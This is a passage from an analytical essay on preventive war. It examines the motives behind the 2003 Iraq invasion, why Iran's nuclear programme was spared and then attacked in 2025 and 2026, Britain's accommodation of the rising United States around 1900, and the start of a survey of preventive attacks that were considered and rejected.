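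The political scientist Ahsan Butt thinks the United States fought the war to demonstrate its strength. After the attacks, he argues, American leaders wanted to restore their country's reputation for power, and Iraq was a convenient target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular with Americans. He quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saying on 11 September that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove that it was "big and strong". The choice of a weak target does not help us decide between Butt's explanation and that of Debs and Monteiro, because a government looking for an easy preventive war would also choose a weak target.

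A third group of scholars stresses the wish to spread democracy. Bush said in February 2003 that free nations "do not breed the ideologies of murder", and his former press secretary, Scott McClellan, later wrote that removing the supposed Iraqi threat was mainly a means of reshaping the Middle East. This motive helps to explain why the plan from the outset included occupying and democratising Iraq, as Washington Monthly points out, which Debs and Monteiro's model does not explain. A government worried only about nuclear facilities might have tried to bomb them. One possible reason the United States did not rely on bombing is that it did not know where the suspected facilities were and thought Saddam would rebuild them.

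George Tenet, the director of the CIA, doubted that WMD were the main cause of the war. He recalled that senior officials seemed uninterested in the details of Iraq's programmes, and took this as a sign that they had decided on other grounds. Tenet had good reason to play down intelligence that his agency had got wrong. But there is evidence that officials believed Iraq had WMD. In September 2002 the Pentagon brought former UN inspectors together to plan the search for the weapons, and a special unit followed the invading troops to look for them. Officials who knew the weapons did not exist would hardly have organised a search that was bound to embarrass them. They could still have believed in the weapons and invaded mainly for another reason.

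### What newer records have added

In 2016 Britain's official Iraq Inquiry released Prime Minister Tony Blair's letters to Bush. On 11 October 2001 Blair wrote that he had "no doubt we need to deal with Saddam", and that they could devise a strategy to carry out later. Butt reads this as agreement on regime change within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The historian Melvyn Leffler, author of a 2023 book on the war, thinks the letters only set a rough timetable for pressing Iraq to disarm.

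Leffler, who also interviewed Bush's officials, concludes that Bush was still undecided in the autumn of 2002, sent inspectors back to find out whether Iraq would disarm peacefully, and chose war only in January 2003. If so, fear of Iraqi weapons was the decisive motive. But these officials have an obvious interest in saying that they went to war reluctantly. The political scientist Michael Mazarr finds that the administration had committed itself to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001, and that its members hardly debated whether invading was a good idea. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* suggests that administration officials may have been so pessimistic about Saddam's cooperation that they had in effect chosen war before the inspections began.

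That suggestion fits the evidence best, because it explains how Bush could have sought inspections sincerely and still dismissed them so quickly. The fear of Iraqi weapons was probably real, and the war probably would not have happened without it, since officials had wanted Saddam gone for years without invading. But a government acting on that fear alone would have had strong reasons to let the inspectors continue in March 2003. Scholars still have only a fraction of the American documents, and any records of how Bush weighed this option may not yet be public.

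## Why was Iran's nuclear programme spared for two decades and then attacked?

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. American and Israeli leaders considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites several times over the next two decades, but held back until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. They feared an Iranian bomb throughout that time, so fear alone cannot explain why Israel attacked when it did.

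Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to about 4 per cent for most power reactors, or about 90 per cent for weapons. Most of the work comes early, because most of the unwanted uranium is removed first. A country that has reached 4 per cent has done about three-quarters of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and one that has reached 60 per cent has done about 99 per cent of it. Analysts therefore watch Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

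Iran also learned to make its own centrifuges. Iraq and Syria had depended on foreign suppliers for the reactors that Israel bombed, but Iran could rebuild by itself, so an attack was likely to achieve less.

### Why Bush refused

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend most of its enrichment work between 2003 and 2005, while the United States was preoccupied with Iraq. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. In late 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this estimate constrained him, because he could hardly justify bombing a country whose weapons programme his own agencies thought had ended.

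In 2008 Israel asked Bush for heavy bunker-busting bombs and for permission to fly through Iraqi airspace, which the United States controlled. He refused. Well over 100,000 American troops were in Iraq, where Iran and the militias it supported could attack them, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary, argued against another war in the region.

Bush also had covert sabotage as an alternative, and his successor, Barack Obama, continued it. A computer worm known as Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept expanding the plant, so the sabotage delayed the programme somewhat but did not stop it.

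### The Israeli debate of 2010–12

In September 2009 Western leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", with too much of its programme beyond the reach of Israeli bombs. His argument was preventive. Israel could lose its chance to stop Iran from getting a weapon before Iran had one, because the deadline depended on what Israel's own weapons could reach.

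The United States could wait longer than Israel because it was developing a 30,000-pound bomb that might reach Fordow. Obama therefore had time to try sanctions and talks first. Israel had to decide whether to attack while it still could or trust an American president to attack later.

Israeli television reported in 2012 that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, had told the security chiefs in 2010 to prepare the armed forces for a possible attack on Iran. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, resisted. Ashkenazi feared that the preparations might start a war, and Dagan objected that only the cabinet could make such a decision. After he retired, Dagan called an attack on Iran "the stupidest thing I have ever heard". He expected it to set off a regional war, with Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Iran, firing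 thousands of rockets at Israel, and he thought it would give Iran a reason to build a bomb.

Dagan had run much of the sabotage campaign, so he had a stake in this alternative to an attack. But he had backed the bombing of the Syrian reactor, and his objections were specific to Iran. Yuval Diskin, a former head of the domestic security service, also publicly opposed an attack.

Barak later said that Israel did not attack in 2010 because Ashkenazi told ministers the army was not ready, in 2011 because two senior ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 because the planned date clashed with a joint exercise with the United States. He did not want to drag the Americans into the war by attacking while their troops were in Israel. Ashkenazi's supporters dispute the claim about readiness.

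Some observers think Netanyahu and Barak were bluffing to get tougher sanctions on Iran. The United States and the European Union did impose much tougher sanctions in 2012, including a European ban on Iranian oil. A bluff is hard to tell from a real plan because both would have involved visible preparations. Even if the plan was real, Israel could expect only a short delay. Leon Panetta, Obama's defense secretary, said in December 2011 that an attack would set back an Iranian bomb by one or two years at best.

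### The 2015 agreement

Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear agreement in July 2015. It required Iran to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 per cent for fifteen years and its working centrifuges by two-thirds for ten, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran*. If the IAEA suspected a violation, Iran had to admit inspectors within 24 days. In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth nearly $100 billion.

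The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* explains that these limits would have kept Iran's breakout time, which had been two or three months before the agreement, at a year or more for at least ten years. By Panetta's estimate, an attack could not match that. Inspectors also could not have checked the results of an attack as they checked the agreement. While the agreement held, Israel and the United States had little to gain from bombing.

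Netanyahu objected that the agreement only postponed the danger. Its limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, after which Iran could have expanded its programme legally. This was a commitment problem, since Iran had made no lasting promise to remain weak and might not have kept one.

But the United States abandoned the bargain first. President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. In April 2021, days after an act of sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent. President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement and failed, partly because he could not give Iran the guarantee it wanted that no later president would withdraw.

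### What had changed by June 2025

By 2025 Iran could make weapons-grade uranium quickly and had a large stock of enriched uranium to start from. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites an IAEA report of 31 May that put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at more than 400 kilograms. The IAEA counts about 42 kilograms as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine or ten. In 2024 American officials had put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one or two weeks.

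A bomb also needs a working design and a way to deliver it. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. Israel said it had evidence of recent work on weapon components. If Gabbard was right, Iran had put itself in a position to build a bomb but had not decided to. Iran was not about to attack Israel, so Israel's attack was preventive, although Israel called it pre-emptive.

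Iran's nuclear progress gave Israel a strong motive to attack but does not explain the timing well. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for four years, and its breakout time had been a few weeks or less for about three. Israel's opportunity to attack had changed more recently.

Hezbollah had been Iran's main means of retaliating against Israel. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed much of its arsenal. Israeli aircraft also damaged Iran's best air defences that October. After Syria's government fell in December, Israel destroyed most of the Syrian air defences on the route to Iran. A May 2025 study by Sam Lair and Jeffrey Lewis, listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran’s bomb*, found the defences around Natanz more "brittle" than expected.

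American policy had also changed. Bush had stopped Israel from attacking in 2008, but Trump did not. His government was holding indirect talks with Iran but demanded that Iran give up enrichment entirely. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update June 26 2025* (2025) notes that Iran had repeatedly rejected this demand. The Congressional Research Service reports that Israel attacked two days before a sixth round of talks, which Iran then cancelled. Talks were still under way when Israel attacked, but the agreement that had once made an attack look pointless was gone, and the two sides were not close to a new one.

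On the day of the attack, Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024, soon after Nasrallah's death. He argued that Iran would hurry to build a bomb now that its allies were broken. On that reasoning, Hezbollah's defeat made an attack easier and more urgent. A leader explaining a war has reason to stress the danger, but the timing of the order suggests opportunity mattered at least as much. As in 1956, when Israel found allies, a better chance of success and lower expected losses could make an attack worthwhile even if the threat was growing no faster.

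The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 probably mattered too. Netanyahu declared afterwards that Israel would no longer wait for threats to emerge, as Ray Takeyh recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*.

### The strikes of 2025 and the delay they caused

Israel bombed Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and killed senior commanders and at least 14 nuclear scientists. Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and then attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Hezbollah did not join the fighting, which killed about 1,000 people in Iran before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

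Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Officials gave very different estimates of the delay.

| Who made the estimate | Date in 2025 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked first assessment | 24 June | A few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel's atomic energy commission | 25 June | Many years |
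| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 28 June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably nearer two |

These estimates conflict less than they seem, because they measure different things. Rebuilding Fordow might take years, while a few rows of centrifuges in a new building could be running within months. Interests also affected the estimates, since the American and Israeli governments wanted the operation to look successful. The Defense Intelligence Agency had less reason to exaggerate, but it made its assessment within days and had low confidence in it.

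The administration's claim that the attack would delay Iran for a long time relied heavily on the destruction of a plant at Isfahan that could turn uranium into metal, a step in making a bomb. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy expert, replied on Arms Control Wonk that making uranium metal is not particularly difficult. If he is right, losing the plant would not delay Iran for long.

The larger gap was that the strikes may not have destroyed Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and Vice President JD Vance admitted on 23 June that the United States did not know whether the stockpile had survived. Some of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan that the bombing had left intact. Iran would need only a small enrichment plant to turn 60 per cent uranium into material for a bomb, so destroying most of its centrifuges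 mattered less than it would have in 2010.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and later allowed inspectors into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On the day before the next war, the agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium and could say nothing about the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the uranium already enriched (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Before the strikes, foreign governments had known roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was, which would have helped them detect a rush for a bomb.

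### The war that began in February 2026

By February 2026 Iran was rebuilding its air defences and replenishing its missile batteries after the 2025 strikes, as Takeyh describes. Around the turn of the year the economic crisis had set off huge protests, and the security forces had killed thousands of people. The United States sent its largest force to the region since 2003 while negotiating with Iran. On 28 February, with those talks unfinished, the United States and Israel attacked.

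The attackers' aims were much wider than in 2025. Trump's stated objectives ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). Both governments also called for new leadership in Iran (House of Commons Library, 2026, *Iran in 2026*). On the first day, the attackers killed Khamenei and several other leaders. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

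Israel's motive seems to have been strongly preventive, though it most wanted to stop Iran from rebuilding its conventional weapons. According to Takeyh, Israeli leaders believed that Iran would build a bomb only once it had rebuilt its conventional forces and felt safe again. They therefore planned to strike from time to time to stop it from restoring its air defences and missiles, a policy they call "mowing the grass". By this reasoning, each strike weakens the target for a while, and its recovery then gives the attacker a reason to strike again.

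The American motive is less clear. Trump said in February that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States, but American intelligence agencies thought such missiles were about a decade away. Takeyh suggests that Trump may have expected to repeat his success in Venezuela, where he had removed the head of state and found a compliant successor. The protests had also persuaded many in Washington that Iran's government was close to collapse. If these were the motives, the war was more opportunistic than preventive, which would help explain why the attackers killed political leaders as well as bombing weapons sites.

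Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases across the Gulf, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Opponents of an attack had warned of this for twenty years. Iran's limited retaliation in 2025 may have led the attackers to discount the warning. But in 2026 Iran's leaders were fighting for their survival, so they had less reason to hold back.

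A ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Pakistan failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, reopen the strait and lift the blockade. It gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. Iran said the draft committed it not to produce nuclear weapons and allowed it to dilute its enriched uranium at home.

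The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Talks in Doha at the start of July covered shipping and money but made no progress on nuclear questions, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran wanted recognition of its control over the strait, including a right to charge tolls. It then attacked commercial ships, the United States bombed targets across Iran, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. AP's *Trump backs away from plan to charge fees* (2026) described the deal as "in tatters" by 14 July, after the United States restored its blockade. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a nuclear agreement.

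In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026), but they did not reach an agreement. By mid-November shipping through the strait was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level, and the two sides continued to exchange limited attacks into December.

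On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the new supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States. He also said that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran and that the government was not considering giving them access to the damaged sites (Xinhua, *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader*, 2026). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

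### Did force buy time?

Supporters of the attacks can point out that Iran has no known nuclear weapon eighteen months after the first strikes. Its main enrichment plants are in ruins and many of its leading scientists are dead. Iran has also lost many of the missiles that could have protected a renewed programme. About a month into the 2026 war, American sources told Reuters that the attacks had destroyed a third of Iran's missiles and probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third, though a leaked American intelligence report in April was less optimistic. On this view, diplomacy had failed by 2025. Iran would not give up enrichment, and even the 2015 limits would have begun to lapse in January 2026.

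The eighteen months are weaker evidence than they look. American intelligence believed that Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb, and if that was right, Iran might not have had one by now even without the attacks. Diplomacy had also delayed the programme. The 2015 agreement kept Iran, under inspection, at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, until the United States left the agreement and Iran responded by exceeding its limits. Force may have produced a longer delay, but nobody outside Iran can measure it without inspections.

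The second war seems to have added little to whatever nuclear delay the first one caused. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran nuclear programme* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after three months of war, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of the programme. The agency could not inspect the damage, so it may have missed some effects. But most of the important plants were wrecked before the second war began, and the uranium was still missing after it. The damage to Iran's missile forces may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* cites officials who say Iran may have begun restoring access to its missile bases and making missiles from stockpiled parts, although the damage to its factories could slow that work.

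The war has also killed thousands of people and disrupted the world's oil supply. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of American military operations up to 1 August at $38 billion, a figure cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) finds that Iran's government has not collapsed or given in. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that the war has strengthened Iran by turning its potential control over the Strait of Hormuz into real leverage. Schmitt, in *The Iran War* (2026), thinks the United States is losing the war despite winning nearly every military engagement.

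Critics also expect Iran to want a bomb more than before. Khamenei had enlarged the nuclear programme step by step but, in Takeyh's account, had resisted calls from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, to change the country's nuclear doctrine. The attackers killed him, and Takeyh expects his successors to avoid large plants under mountains and build many small workshops with advanced centrifuges, hoping that some escape detection. There is a precedent in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's programme became larger and more secret after the strike on Osirak. But Iran's leaders know that foreign intelligence services have penetrated their government deeply, and they might fear another attack if they are caught building a weapon. Iran still denies that it wants one, and no public evidence shows that it has decided to build one.

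The attacks have also made a settlement harder to reach. The United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it, and Iran was then attacked twice during negotiations, so its leaders have good reason to doubt that concessions would protect them. Giving up its enriched uranium would do more than any other step to reduce the fear of an Iranian bomb. But Iran's security chief has ruled out sending it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

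Outsiders do not yet know where all the uranium is, whether Iran is enriching in secret, or what Mojtaba Khamenei intends. In Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials say that even if inspectors return, their success will depend on how much access they get. The records of the American and Israeli decisions are still secret, so historians cannot yet compare what leaders said in private with their public warnings, or tell whether Trump would have attacked in 2026 if the protests had not made Iran's government look so weak.

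## Why did Britain make way for the United States around 1900 and not fight it?

Between 1895 and 1906 Britain gave way to the United States in a series of disputes in the Americas and withdrew most of its forces from the region. Britain had the world's largest navy throughout, and its leaders knew that American power was growing faster than their own. They chose accommodation, making concessions to the rising state instead of fighting it or trying to hold it back.

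The table shows the shift, with Germany for comparison. The historian Paul Kennedy collected the industrial and naval figures in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), and the populations are rounded census figures.

| Measure | Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 1880 | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| | 1910 | 45 | 92 | 65 |
| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
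| | 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| | 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 |
| Warships (thousand tons) | 1880 | 650 | 169 | 88 |
| | 1900 | 1,065 | 333 | 285 |
| | 1910 | 2,174 | 824 | 964 |

By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain but had less than a third of Britain's warship tonnage, because it had not yet tried to catch up at sea.

### What Britain gave up

The first dispute was over the border between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana. In July 1895 Richard Olney, the US secretary of state, demanded that Britain accept arbitration. He cited the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European interference in the Americas, and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, did not reply until December, when he refused. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland sent Congress a message that indirectly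 threatened war, and Salisbury soon accepted arbitration (Adams 2002, *Our Brothers Across the Ocean*). The tribunal awarded Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, but Britain had conceded that the United States could intervene in a quarrel between Britain and a third country.

Britain next gave way over a canal across Central America. An 1850 treaty required Britain and the United States to build any such canal together and barred both from fortifying it. The Americans wanted sole control after their war with Spain in 1898, when the battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco around South America to the Caribbean. In February 1900 Britain agreed that the United States could build and run the canal alone if it stayed neutral and open to all ships, even in wartime. The US Senate then amended the agreement so that American forces could defend the canal.

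The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, would have preferred that nobody build the canal, because it would strengthen the American navy. But Lord Lansdowne, the new foreign secretary, objected more to how the Senate had made its amendments than to what they said. He complained privately that the Americans had thrown their amendments on the floor and expected Britain to "pick them up and swallow them". He rejected the amended treaty, waited for the Americans to approach him more politely, and then conceded almost everything. In July 1901 he told the cabinet that the rule against fortifications was "of no practical value to us". The Hay–Pauncefote treaty, signed that November, allowed the United States to police the canal with its own troops and dropped the promise of free passage in wartime.

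Canada had wanted Britain to withhold concessions on the canal until the Americans settled the boundary between Canada and Alaska. Britain refused, giving up its best leverage. In 1903 the boundary question went to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. He sided with the Americans on the main point, which cut Canada off from the sea along the Alaskan panhandle, and the Canadian members refused to sign the award. Canada bore the loss from this concession, and Canadians concluded that Britain would no longer back them against the United States.

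The military withdrawal followed in 1904, when the Admiralty abolished its Pacific squadron and its North America and West Indies squadron, and closed the dockyards at Halifax, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and Esquimalt, on the Pacific. Canada took over the defence of both ports from July 1905. In April 1905 ministers and officers discussed basing submarines at Halifax to reassure the Canadians. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, objected that everyone would see the submarines were aimed at the United States, and the idea went no further.

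### What British leaders expected

Britain's leaders foresaw its decline. The navy followed a two-power standard, which required the British fleet to match the next two largest combined. In September 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, warned the cabinet that meeting this standard would be "beyond the strength of this country" if the Americans used all their resources to build warships. He proposed measuring the navy against France and Russia and leaving the United States out. The public could read similar forecasts in *The Americanisation of the World*, where the journalist Stead (1902) began his preface with the arrival of the United States as the greatest of world powers.

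In 1902, Salisbury thought Britain had missed its chance to fight a preventive war against the United States. He wrote that America was bound to forge ahead and that "nothing can restore the equality between us", in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a collection of quotations. He thought Britain could have reduced American power to "manageable proportions" by intervening in the Civil War of 1861–65, but that a nation does not get two such chances.

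By 1895 Britain no longer had the chance that Salisbury regretted missing. In the 1860s it could have helped the South secede, which would have left two weaker countries in place of one strong one. Three decades later the United States was united and had about 70 million people. The Royal Navy could have blockaded its ports and shelled its coast but could not have made the country permanently smaller, so even a victory would hardly have stopped the Americans from outgrowing Britain.

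Defeat was also likely on land. Britain had worried about defending Canada since the War of 1812, its last war with the United States. Bourne's *Britain and the balance of power in North America, 1815-1908* covers nearly a century of forts, lake fleets and border crises. The writer Goldwin Smith pointed out in 1901 that Canada had an open frontier of about 4,000 miles, and that one hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut its transcontinental railway. Smith, who expected Canada to join the United States, may have exaggerated, but British officers reached similar conclusions. In December 1904 Fisher told Selborne that Britain could not escape an "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" and that he would not spend a man or a pound on defending Canada.

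Other officers were less pessimistic. In July 1904, Lord Roberts, the army's commander-in-chief, and his director of military operations added a secret note to the minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main strategy body. They argued that Halifax could probably hold out against an early American attack and that Britain should keep it strong enough to do so. Foreign Office officials also noticed, in a military attaché's report on how the Americans might invade Canada, that the United States was quite unprepared for an immediate war. Fisher was therefore describing the probable end of a war more than its first months. He also had a reason to call the defence of Canada hopeless, because he wanted to bring ships home.

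In the two-period model, a declining state with poor odds has little reason to attack, and by 1904 few British officers would have rated their chances in a North American war highly. But poor odds cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with worse odds.

### More pressing rivals

Britain already had too many enemies to want a war with the United States. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, Russia was pressing towards India and northern China, and from 1899 to 1902 much of the British army was fighting the Boers in South Africa. In December 1900 Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wrote that Britain had to size its navy against the combined fleets of France and Russia.

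Germany became Britain's main worry only after most of the concessions. The German emperor angered Britain in January 1896, during the Venezuelan crisis, by congratulating the Boer leader Paul Kruger on defeating a British raid, but some British ministers were still trying to ally with Germany in the late 1890s. Selborne admitted in April 1902 that he had not realised how intensely Germans hated Britain. That December, Britain and Germany were jointly blockading Venezuela to collect debts, which alarmed members of parliament who feared offending the Americans. Fear of Germany therefore helps to explain the naval withdrawal of 1904 but not the canal treaty, and even in 1904 the Committee of Imperial Defence was preoccupied with Russia and India.

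Britain wanted to settle its quarrels because it was under pressure from other rivals, and it also made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and an agreement with France in 1904. That pressure does not explain why its terms with the United States were so one-sided. France recognised Britain's position in Egypt in return for a free hand in Morocco, whereas the Americans gave almost nothing in return for Britain's concessions on the canal. Canada's exposure to American attack and Britain's belief that the Americans would act anyway explain the difference better. Salisbury told Queen Victoria in February 1900 that if Britain had refused to revise the old canal treaty, the Americans might have abandoned it altogether.

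The political scientist Aaron Friedberg, in *The Weary Titan* (1988), describes how the British government assessed the country's decline piecemeal, with the Treasury, the Admiralty and the army each measuring a different part of it. That fits the American case, since Britain seems never to have made one overall decision to leave the western hemisphere to the United States. Adams likewise finds that Lansdowne treated each dispute separately and judged how strongly the Americans felt before deciding how much to concede.

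### What the Americans wanted

The United States asked for things that Britain could do without. A fortified canal and a strip of Alaskan coast did not endanger the British Isles, India or the trade routes between them. Lansdowne was willing to concede these interests, but not ones he considered vital. The Americans showed some restraint in return. During the Boer War, President William McKinley stayed neutral and refused to press for mediation, although many Americans sympathised with the Boers.

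Canada was the exception. It mattered a great deal to Britain, and the United States could not bind itself to leave it alone, so there was a commitment problem, as in the cases that ended in war. In February 1903 a congressman proposed asking Britain's price for all or part of Canada. The proposal got little support, but Lansdowne called it "a remarkable Resolution". Fighting would not have solved the commitment problem, because a war would have exposed Canada to the invasion that Britain feared. Britain could best protect Canada by giving the Americans no reason to take it.

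### Trade and kinship

War would have been expensive for Britain, which bought about a quarter of its imports from the United States, including much of its food and cotton. The Board of Trade also favoured the canal because it expected British shipping to benefit. But ministers seldom gave trade as their reason for conceding. Closer trade with the United States even worried supporters of imperial unity, who feared that the Caribbean colonies' economic ties to Britain were weakening. By 1900 Jamaica sent 64 per cent of its exports to the United States.

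Kori Schake, who wrote *Safe Passage* (2017), a history of the transition, gives more weight to shared language and institutions. She told Nelson, in *Bow to the Hegemon*, that war was most likely in 1895, when 354 members of the British parliament wrote to Congress urging arbitration. In her view, Britain was becoming more democratic while the United States was becoming an empire, so the two countries came to resemble each other and no other country, and this "sense of sameness" left room for compromise.

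Some British leaders felt a kinship with Americans. Arthur Balfour, who became prime minister in 1902, said during the Venezuelan crisis that war with the United States would have "the unnatural horror of a civil war". Lansdowne fits Schake's argument less well. Adams found that he spoke of a shared race in speeches when relations looked shaky, but found no mention of it in his private letters. Lambert (2016), in *Two Hundred Years of Anglo-American Relations, 1782-2012*, warns that a story of growing shared identity is rosy hindsight that hides deep cultural differences. A common language had not prevented the War of 1812 or the decades of hostility that followed. Americans were also slower to warm to Britain than the British were to warm to them, and the Senate rejected a general arbitration treaty in 1897. Some of their later goodwill rested on a myth that a British captain had stopped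 the German navy from interfering at Manila in 1898.

Britain conceded mainly for strategic reasons. Kinship seems to have mattered mostly because it made retreat easier to defend at home. A government risked looking weak if it gave way to France or Russia, but it could present the same concession to American "kinsmen" as friendship.

### Why Germany seemed more dangerous

In 1900 the German navy was slightly smaller than the American one, and Germany had much less industry than the United States. By 1910 the German navy was larger than the American one but still less than half the size of Britain's. Yet Britain built ships to stay ahead of Germany and came to treat war with the United States as unthinkable.

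Trade explains little of this difference, because Britain and Germany were also major trading partners. Racial sentiment does not explain much either, because in 1899 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, called for an understanding with Germany as well as the United States, arguing that all three peoples were related. Political institutions may have mattered more, since the German emperor and his generals answered to parliament much less than British ministers did.

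Geography and aims best explain why Britain treated the United States differently from Germany. Germany kept its battle fleet in the North Sea, within a day's sailing of the British coast, and had one of the strongest armies in Europe. If Britain lost control of those waters, it could face invasion or starvation. The American fleet was 3,000 miles away, in seas where Britain could accept being weaker, and the United States had only a small army. Britain could also satisfy the Americans with concessions in their own region, while a German fleet in the North Sea would remain a threat whatever colonies Britain offered.

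### How far the case can be generalised

Britain's retreat shows that a state can foresee the loss of its primacy, lose it completely and still not fight the state that replaces it. But in 1901 ministers were giving up primacy only in the Americas. Britain gave up naval supremacy when the United States gained equality at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, as War on the Rocks describes. By then the two countries had fought a world war on the same side. Some suspicion remained, and the American army and navy still drew up plans in the 1920s for a war with the British Empire.

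Scholars disagree about how rare a peaceful outcome is. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which presents Graham Allison's research, counts four peaceful cases among sixteen. Schake accepts only the British-American case as a peaceful change of the world's leading power, and admits that a statistician would draw no conclusion from it. RAND's *Book Review* (2018) of her book calls the transition an aberration, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* stresses how precarious it was.

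Several conditions may have been peculiar to this case. An ocean separated the two countries, and Britain had more dangerous rivals closer to home. The Americans left much of their potential naval power unused for two decades, so Britain never faced a threshold shift. Britain could also keep the peace partly by giving up Canadian claims. A shared language made it easier for Britain to give way, but a declining state without that bond might still have accepted the same bargain if its rival was as far away and wanted as little that the declining state considered vital.

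## Who considered a preventive attack and decided against it?

A list of wars cannot show how often fear of a rising rival leads to war. If leaders attacked eight times, a historian who studied only those wars could not tell whether leaders had seriously feared a rival's growth ten times or a hundred. We need the cases in which leaders had the motive and held back, as Britain did with the United States around 1900, Germany did several times before 1914, and Israel and the United States did with Iran until 2025. Governments also chose not to attack Germany in 1936, the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945, China in 1964 and 1969, and North Korea in 1994. This list is incomplete, because a proposal rejected in a private conversation may leave no record.

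### Germany in the Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest to France, and Germany accepted the ban again in the Locarno treaty of 1925. While the zone had no German troops, France could march into Germany's industrial heartland if Germany attacked France's allies in eastern Europe. Adolf Hitler introduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936. Once he fortified the border, France would lose its easiest way of restraining him.

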